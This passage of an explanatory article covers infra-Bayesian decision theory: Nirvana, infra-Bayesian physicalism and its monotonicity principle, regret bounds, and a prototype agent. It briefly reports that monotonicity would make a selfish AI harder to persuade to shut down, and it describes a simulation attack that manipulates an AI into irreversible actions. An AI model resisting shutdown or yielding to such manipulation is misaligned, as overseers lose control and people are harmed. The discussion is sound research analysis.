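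A small chance of error makes the problem pseudocausal. If Omega fills the box wrongly 1% of the time, an agent whose policy Omega mispredicted sometimes sees a full box, takes only that one and reaches Nirvana. Nirvana is an infinite reward, so any positive probability of it deters Murphy. For a perfect Omega, Kosoy and Appel extend the mathematics to allow possible events with infinitesimal probability, and Murphy avoids even an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana.

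Perfect prediction causes trouble only when a false prediction keeps the agent out of the situation where it could prove the prediction wrong. Suppose a perfect predictor threatens only people it expects to give in. If it falsely predicts that an agent will give in, it threatens the agent, which can then refuse and prove the prediction wrong. This problem is therefore pseudocausal, as are counterfactual mugging and the original Newcomb's problem.

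### Infinite reward or reward 1 for ever

Nirvana can also be finite, giving the agent the maximum reward of 1 on every later step. Murphy then weighs the harm from a false prediction against the chance that the agent exposes it. In Transparent Newcomb with a 1% error rate, suppose the agent takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty. An accurate prediction is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = $99.01 to this agent. A false prediction that it always takes both is worth $0.99 plus 1% of the value of Nirvana. Murphy will therefore choose the false prediction unless Nirvana is worth more than $9,802, nearly a hundred times the main prize.

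Maximum reward forever can be enough if the agent has a long future and cares about it, but not if the revealing situation is very improbable or very far off. The finite version therefore covers fewer problems, though its mathematics is cleaner and fits better with learning theory. Kosoy and Appel used the infinite version in 2020 because they wanted to match UDT as fully as possible. This caused many small difficulties, such as when the negative measures used elsewhere in the theory could turn an infinite reward into an infinite loss.

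They proved that one can use the infinite version to translate any suitable set of policy-dependent environments into an acausal hypothesis. The agent's best policies are then exactly those with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. If the set contains only one environment, there is no worst case to consider, so the agent does what UDT recommends.

"Suitable" means that changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect now. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, Omega can fill the box if it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but it cannot make the decision depend on whether the agent one-boxes forever. The theorem also assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel call their tour of these decision problems "cheating, in a sense", because an agent that has to discover that it faces a predictor has a harder task.

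They also showed that adding Nirvana converts pseudocausal hypotheses into causal ones, and that removing it recovers the originals. People who find Nirvana ugly can work with belief functions instead. Appel later wrote that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows directly from making the mathematics as elegant as possible.

One critic still saw the difficulty with Transparent Newcomb as a limitation of the theory, arguing that an agent should ask which choices logically cause its program to succeed, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent mostly considers the statistics of its environment. Kosoy partly agreed, because an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn, and it isn't given a complete system of logical relationships. But Kosoy denied that the theory treats the environment as a black box, since its hypotheses reflect the structure of these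 problems and an agent can use that structure to learn faster. This reply explains why an agent might do without logical causes, but it doesn't make the perfect version of Transparent Newcomb any more natural to express.

### Why physics needs bridge rules

All these hypotheses describe the world from the agent's point of view, as rules for what it will observe, whereas physics describes fields and particles and gives no observer a special role. MIRI uses the term "naturalized induction" for the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, which is part of the problem of embedded agency. Kosoy and Appel proposed a solution in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published on 30 November 2021.

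To use the laws of physics as a hypothesis, an ordinary learning agent also needs bridge rules, which translate the physical state of the world into its camera's pixel values, and its motor commands into physical changes. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to specify than the laws of physics. An agent that follows Occam's razor typically halves a hypothesis's prior weight for each extra bit, so the bridge rules give the true hypothesis a very low prior weight.

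Kosoy and Appel argue that extra complexity can do much more harm when an agent has to act than when it only has to predict. Solomonoff induction, the idealised predictor, would overcome this penalty after a modest number of mistakes. But an agent that must guess an n-bit password, and learns only whether each guess was right, may need about 2ⁿ attempts, or about a million for 20 bits.

Kosoy gave another example in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. This event is very simple to describe in pixels, so the AI needs only a few extra bits to add the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever it happens. A physicist would reject that hypothesis at once, because a camera is a complicated object with no special place in the laws of physics.

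Bridge rules might also leave an AI open to manipulation. Kosoy described a scenario, due to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which beings in another universe simulate the AI and record its observations somewhere easy to describe. If this shortens the bridge rules by 100 bits, and the simulation and real-world hypotheses are otherwise equally complex, the AI will consider the simulation 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the real world. The simulators can then make it expect a disaster unless it takes some irreversible action that suits them. Kosoy and Appel argue that without bridge rules the simulation hypothesis would lose its overwhelming advantage, although such attacks would still be possible.

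### Which computations are running

A physicalist hypothesis is a set of joint distributions over the possible states or histories of the universe, described in whatever terms the hypothesis uses, and the possible outputs of every program. Because the distributions are joint, the hypothesis can express how physics and computation are connected. For instance, the number on a computer's screen should match the output of the program the computer is running.

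This connection gives a test for whether the universe is running a program. The test compares how the physical world would look if the program output 0 with how it would look if the program output 1. There is no reason to think the program is running if the two worlds would look exactly alike, and it is certainly running if they would have nothing in common.

There are also cases in between. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions share a probability of 0.2 on "on" and 0.1 on "off", for a total overlap of 0.3, so the program is running with a probability of at least 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is Knightian uncertainty, because the program may or may not be running in that portion.

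Kosoy and Appel generalise this test to all programs at once with an operation they call the bridge transform. It pairs each physical state with the set of lists of program outputs that the state does not rule out. The set must include the true list. Roughly speaking, the hypothesis must also allow the same physical state to occur with any other list in the set. The smaller the set, the more the physical world reveals about computations.

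The test needs Knightian uncertainty about what programs output. If the agent already knows that 2 + 2 is 4, it cannot compare that world with one where the answer is 5. If the agent instead uses a single ordinary probability distribution, the transform fails, implying that nearly every program is always running.

The agent finds itself in the world by applying the same test to its own source code, the program that computes its policy. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes first that its program would raise the left hand on seeing red, and then that it would raise the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe is running the program with a red room as input, which means the agent will see a red room.

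This replaces the bridge rules and makes the towel hypothesis more complex. Describing a physics that changes whenever the agent sees black now requires specifying the agent's program within the laws of physics, which adds about as many bits as the source code contains.

A physicalist agent considers only whether the universe is running its program with a given input, not how many copies are running. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that two servers in different rooms might seem to be two copies of an AI, but that it is less clear how many copies are running on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors.

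To choose a policy, the agent supposes that its program follows that policy and calculates the expected reward. It does this only for histories in which the universe also ran the program at every earlier stage. Otherwise it would have to account for simulations of itself that start with false memories, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn.

Kosoy and Appel compared their theory with the older one and found that, for causal hypotheses, a selfish physicalist agent gives each policy the same value as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent would. The values can differ for pseudocausal hypotheses. For example, if a coin lands heads and Omega decides whether to pay the agent by simulating what it would have done on tails, a selfish physicalist may count what happens in the simulation as happening to itself. They expected that one could avoid this for agents that aren't selfish, but left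 it for later work.

### The monotonicity principle

A physicalist agent's rewards depend on which computations are running and what they output. A selfish agent might want the universe to run its program with pleasant inputs. An agent that wants diamonds values computations that simulate a world containing diamonds, and doesn't care whether the diamonds are physical or simulated.

The agent's values must also satisfy the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never lowers the reward. This is because the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't. A description of the world in terms of atoms might reveal computations that a description in terms of tables and chairs leaves out, and there could always be a still finer description. If the agent disliked a program, Murphy could assume it was running somewhere, whatever the agent did.

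Suppose one program simulates a happy life and another simulates a life of suffering. The second column below shows the rewards an agent starts with. In each case, Murphy can add programs but cannot remove any, so the agent ends up with the rewards in the third column.

| Programs known to be running | Original reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 |
| Happy life only | 1 | 0.2 |
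| Suffering only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The agent originally preferred an empty world to one with only suffering in it. In the worst case the two are equally bad, so the preference doesn't affect what the agent does.

No outcome can therefore be worse for any physicalist agent than the destruction of the universe, and creating a separate world can never do harm. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death. Kosoy and Appel noted that this would make a selfish AI harder to persuade to shut down.

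One reader asked how the theory could describe human values at all, since people can easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know", and offered four possibilities. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so. The formalism may be wrong, although the easiest repair would stop the theory from handling more detailed descriptions of the world consistently. People who would rather die than suffer may be assigning some probability to an afterlife, so that death is not quite the worst case. Or perhaps one should simply accept the principle.

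One commenter found that last option plausible. The commenter suggested that evolution gave people an exaggerated aversion to suffering because it worked well enough in practice, and that an ideal reasoner would never prefer not to exist, but called this speculative. Even if it is true, it explains only where the preference came from, and an AI meant to serve people would still have to respect that preference.

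Kosoy and Appel argued that the damage might be limited in practice. An AI that learned its user's values in this form would go wrong mainly when it had to choose between the end of everything and something worse, and by then something else would already have gone terribly wrong. The AI might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, though they saw little incentive for it to do so. They acknowledged they might have missed other failures. About a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory, and said every solution required accepting something philosophically strange. But Kosoy thought physicalism was the best available guess about naturalized induction.

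By then Kosoy had also built an alignment proposal on it, called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). The AI would look for the agents whose actions led to its existence, work out which of them was its user, infer that user's values and help achieve them. At the time, Kosoy considered PreDCA the most promising approach to alignment. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* called it a work in progress and questioned whether it could separate people's real values from the biases of their civilisation.

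## What the theory guarantees about learning

### Regret against a partial hypothesis

In the decision problems above, the agent already had the right hypothesis. Kosoy's alignment proposals need an agent that can find the right hypothesis, so the theory needs a definition of learning that applies to hypotheses describing only part of the world.

Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. A law (the later name for a belief function) allows many environments, so the infra-Bayesian version compares worst cases:

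R(π, Λ) = the maximum of E_Λ(π′)[f] over all policies π′, minus E_Λ(π)[f].

Here E_Λ(π)[f] is the lowest expected reward that the law Λ allows when the agent follows policy π.

Suppose that under one law, slot machine A pays 1 with probability at least 0.5 and machine B with probability at least 0.3. An agent that always plays A has no regret against this law, even if B would have paid every time. But several laws can be true at once. If B always pays with probability at least 0.9, a second law with that bound is also true, and an agent with low regret against both laws must earn about 0.9 per pull. The guarantee is therefore as good as the most favourable true law among the agent's hypotheses.

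An agent needs time to learn, so theorists study what happens as its time horizon grows. They multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1, and rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. The agent then cares mostly about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps. A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret against every law in the class tends to 0 as γ tends to 1.

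Some classes are not learnable because they contain traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi gives an example with two environments. In one, choosing X on the first move leads to the maximum reward forever and choosing Y leads to the minimum forever. The other reverses this. No policy does well in both, however long the agent lives.

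Infra-Bayesianism's learning guarantees are for worlds where the agent can recover from its early mistakes. The real world is full of traps that an agent can't recover from, most obviously death. Classical learning theory has no good account of what an agent should do when it might face a trap, and infra-Bayesianism does not try to supply one.

### Infra-bandits

In a classical bandit, each action (or "arm") has a fixed probability distribution over outcomes. In an infra-bandit, each arm has a fixed credal set, and Murphy picks a distribution from it every time the agent plays that arm. Murphy knows the agent's policy, so it can avoid picking the worst distributions for a while to mislead the agent.

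A simple policy learns any class of infra-bandits. It usually plays the arm with the highest average reward so far, and it never stops trying the other arms, though it does so less and less often. Suppose the best arm under the true law guarantees an average reward of c. By the law of large numbers, the agent's average on that arm will eventually be at least about c. If the agent prefers another arm, that arm's average so far must be at least as high.

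Murphy gains nothing by making a machine pay well at first and then stop paying. Suppose machine A guarantees 0.5 per pull, and Murphy makes machine B pay 1 per pull for 100 pulls and 0 after that. The agent stays with B until its average drops to 0.5, which takes another 100 pulls. By then it has earned 100 from 200 pulls, which is what A guaranteed. The agent spends a shrinking share of its time trying other machines, so its regret tends to 0.

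Kosoy proved a similar result for worlds with memory. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, but the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. In an infra-POMDP, Murphy chooses those probabilities from a credal set. An infra-POMDP is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does, which rules out traps. Any class of communicating infra-POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable.

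If a learnable class has countably many laws, the agent can also learn it by giving each law a positive prior weight and following the policy that maximises the weighted average of the worst cases. Finding that policy usually takes far too much computation, so Matolcsi mainly asks what follows from low regret alone.

### Outside the hypothesis class

The hope was that partial hypotheses would give guarantees even when none of them describes the world exactly. Matolcsi first shows how a classical agent can fail. The agent earns 1 for action X and 0 for action Y, whatever it observes, so it should always choose X. Its hypotheses are all classical bandits that produce observations of 0 or 1. It chooses Y as long as the observations run 010101…, and switches to X for good once the pattern breaks.

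In a bandit, the observations soon break the pattern 010101…. If they are fair coin flips, the agent makes two mistakes on average, and the average is at most 2.2 in any other bandit. So few mistakes are negligible over a long life, so the policy has low regret on every hypothesis. But if the world does produce 010101… forever, the agent always chooses Y and earns nothing.

Matolcsi found the example contrived, since it is unclear why anyone would end up with such an agent, but it shows that low regret inside a class guarantees nothing outside it. Adding hypotheses leaves the same problem with other sequences. A POMDP with a few states can produce 010101…, but no finite number of states can produce the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else. (A number is square-free if no square greater than 1 divides it, so the first 0s are at positions 4, 8, 9 and 12.) Every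 hypothesis in the larger class gives a long stretch of this sequence almost no probability, so a policy can fail on it and still have low regret.

To test the infra-Bayesian version, Matolcsi gave the agent an extra reward of 10 whenever it observes a 0. If the agent's hypotheses are all infra-bandits, it can still fail on 010101…. But if Murphy is free to show 1s nearly all the time, it would have to give the agent an average of 5 extra per turn by showing 0s, just to make it lose 1. If Murphy doesn't have that freedom, it can't keep the pattern going for long. Either way, the agent's failure on this sequence hardly changes the worst case, so it adds almost no regret.

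The agent does better on the square-free sequence if its hypotheses include a suitable partial law. Suppose one law fixes every fourth and every ninth bit at 0 and leaves the rest to Murphy. A third of the bits are then fixed, so an agent that always chooses X is sure of 10/3 + 1, or about 4.33 per turn.

Suppose the agent's policy is to choose Y whenever the observations match the square-free sequence. The law allows Murphy to produce that sequence, in which about 39% of the bits are 0, and the agent then earns only 3.92 per turn. This policy has a regret of 0.41 per turn against the law, so an agent that has learned the law can't follow it, even though the law only partly describes the sequence.

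The protection depends on the size of the rewards. Murphy gives up about 0.59 per turn in extra 0s to make the agent lose 1. If each 0 were worth 20 instead of 10, Murphy would lose more from the trick than it gained, and the agent would need a finer law, such as one that also fixes every twenty-fifth bit. The agent needs a law that describes its world closely enough, though not exactly.

An agent that follows the best policy for its prior can still choose badly if the prior is strange. Matolcsi imagined an agent whose observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising 1,000 turns of 0s if the agent chooses Y until turn 1,000. When the 0s don't arrive, a new message makes the same promise for turn 10,000. If the prior favours hypotheses in which the messages are true, and very few other hypotheses predict Morse code, a Bayesian agent keeps believing the messages and choosing Y for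 about 18% of its expected lifespan. A similar prior over laws could mislead an infra-Bayesian agent too. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, but a simplicity prior might also protect the Bayesian agent.

### The hot stove

A person can learn that a hot stove burns without understanding the rest of the world, and infra-Bayesianism was meant to capture this kind of learning. Matolcsi argued that it doesn't quite succeed. Suppose an agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand, and then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, good luck that none of its laws explains. The regret bound ensures only that the agent's total reward won't fall far below what a true law guarantees. The agent is now well above that level, so it could burn its hand and still satisfy the bound.

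Adding laws that limit how bad everything else can be might fix this, such as "the stove burns, and the rest of life is worth at least c on average". But it is hard to choose the period for the average. If a law requires at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will break it. If the average covers the agent's whole life, the law has to depend on γ, and then the class may no longer be learnable. For example, under a law that depends on γ, the stove could burn for the first half of the agent's life and then turn things to gold, and the agent could test this only by spending half its life getting burned.

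In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy replied that the agent touches the stove to explore. She argued that any agent that learns must sometimes test unlikely hypotheses, and that people who played with chemicals may have looked just as foolish before they discovered chemistry. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring, because it had already burned its hand many times, and that it was strange that a change in the weather could cancel the guarantee.

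Kosoy agreed that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but thought that a natural learning algorithm would touch it only if some plausible hypothesis recommended doing so. Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude the behaviour. The first attempt required the agent to converge on an optimal policy for the true law, which made no sense because two laws can both be true and have no optimal policy in common. Kosoy tentatively concluded that the agent may have to touch the stove now and then, since with a rich enough prior there is always some way that touching it might help. This is a reasonable defence of particular algorithms, but it doesn't close the gap Matolcsi found in the theorem.

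Matolcsi concluded that the provable guarantees are "pretty weak" but still improve on classical theory, which needs the full environment to be among the hypotheses. Matolcsi doubted that anyone would find a class of laws detailed enough to give good guarantees and small enough for an agent to represent. Kosoy was more hopeful, partly because the success of deep learning suggests that simple algorithms can handle a very wide range of problems.

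### How fast an agent can learn

Learnability means only that regret eventually becomes negligible. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives bounds on how quickly this happens. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action, Murphy picks a distribution from the credal set for that action, and the agent sees the outcome and calculates its reward. Murphy can react to everything that has happened so far. An "action" can also be a policy for a whole episode of many steps, after which the world resets, so mistakes in one episode can't reduce the reward the agent can guarantee in the next.

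Regret depends on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. Suppose the agent has an estimate of how the world responds to each action. Its next action should either earn a good reward or help show where the estimate is wrong. The coefficient measures how much reward the agent risks losing when it balances these aims as well as possible. Roughly, it is the largest gap between the reward a law guarantees and the reward the agent expects from its estimate, counting only laws that the agent's actions can't distinguish from the estimate to within a tolerance ε.

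Appel and Kosoy had to adapt this to sets. A law that allows any probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.7 is consistent with a fair coin, so they measure the distance from the estimate to the nearest distribution the law allows. They also made the cut-off gradual. A law at twice the permitted squared distance counts half as much, whereas the original version would ignore it.

Their algorithm updates its estimate each round and randomises over actions in the way that minimises the coefficient. Its regret is at most

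2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

Here dec(ε) is the coefficient for the least favourable estimate, β limits the total distance between the estimates and a true law, α limits how much the estimates exceed the agent's actual reward, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. The algorithm has to control α and β separately because an estimate can be consistent with a true law and still be too high. This happens, for example, when the law guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the actual reward is 0.8, and the estimate is 0.9.

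To control both errors, the algorithm simulates a prediction market. Each law has a bettor who makes money if the law is true and the estimates conflict with it. Another bettor, a pessimist, makes money if the estimates are too optimistic. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor who kept winning would end up with more than that total, so the errors must stay small. β grows only logarithmically with the number of laws N, and α grows like √T.

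If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimation errors grow slowly enough, regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this. The upper and lower bounds on regret differ. For instance, when the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4), ignoring estimation errors, and the lower bound grows like T^(1/2).

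Appel and Kosoy applied the method to two cases. One is robust linear bandits, where linear equations connect the arms, so playing one arm gives information about others. Kosoy had already proved a bound for this case that grows like √T and with the square of the number of unknown dimensions. The new bound grows in proportion to the number of unknown dimensions.

The other case is reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most H√(S³AT), whereas the best earlier bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). Over a million episodes, the part that depends on T falls from 10,000 to 1,000. (The extra factor of H in the older bound comes from allowing larger total rewards.)

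The paper does not cover how long the computations take. Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement learning algorithm is not efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could match its √T regret growth.

### What a computer can do in reasonable time

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one kind of linear bandit. The arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball, and each law is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. A technical condition prevents the solutions of these equations from just grazing the edge of the outcome ball. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem, and its regret grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, where √T is the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

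The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and average outcome it treats as possible. It chooses an arm that would do well if Murphy stayed close to the ellipsoid, and plays it repeatedly. If the average outcome lies too far outside, the algorithm expands the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each expansion is so large that only about log T of them can occur.

An earlier version played each arm for a fixed number of rounds, n, before checking. Its regret was about n + T/√n, which is T^(2/3) for the best choice of n. The final version checks after every round and moves on as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

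Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless many other apparently intractable problems have one too. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. The simplex result is discouraging because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex.

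In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true law. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the law is known, but learning is still hard. A fast planning method would therefore not be enough to make learning fast.

### A working agent

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state. The agent stores the corner points of its belief sets and a summary of the past suited to the type of problem. For a bandit, the summary is a count of the pulls and rewards for each arm. At every step, the agent calculates the worst-case value of each policy on a fixed list, follows the policy with the best worst-case value and updates its beliefs. Given a single a-measure,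 it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four test bandits.

Aryal and colleagues' main experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. They call this a trap, although the agent can carry on afterwards. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. The Bayesian agents give the risky world a prior probability, while the infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. Regret here is relative to the best policy for the actual world, not to what a law guarantees.

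| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. Its caution also led to high regret in safe worlds. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret there, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls. Once the agent had learned which arm gave the higher reward, it avoided that arm, because that arm was the dangerous one in the worst case.

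In another test, one arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of Bayesian agents whose priors put all their weight on one extreme combination of probabilities. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have chosen the second arm. The test also doesn't involve learning, since the infra-Bayesian agent would keep playing the second arm however often the first one gave a reward.

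The agent also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem, taking one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below. Aryal and colleagues had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They have not yet extended the design to problems that require planning over several steps.
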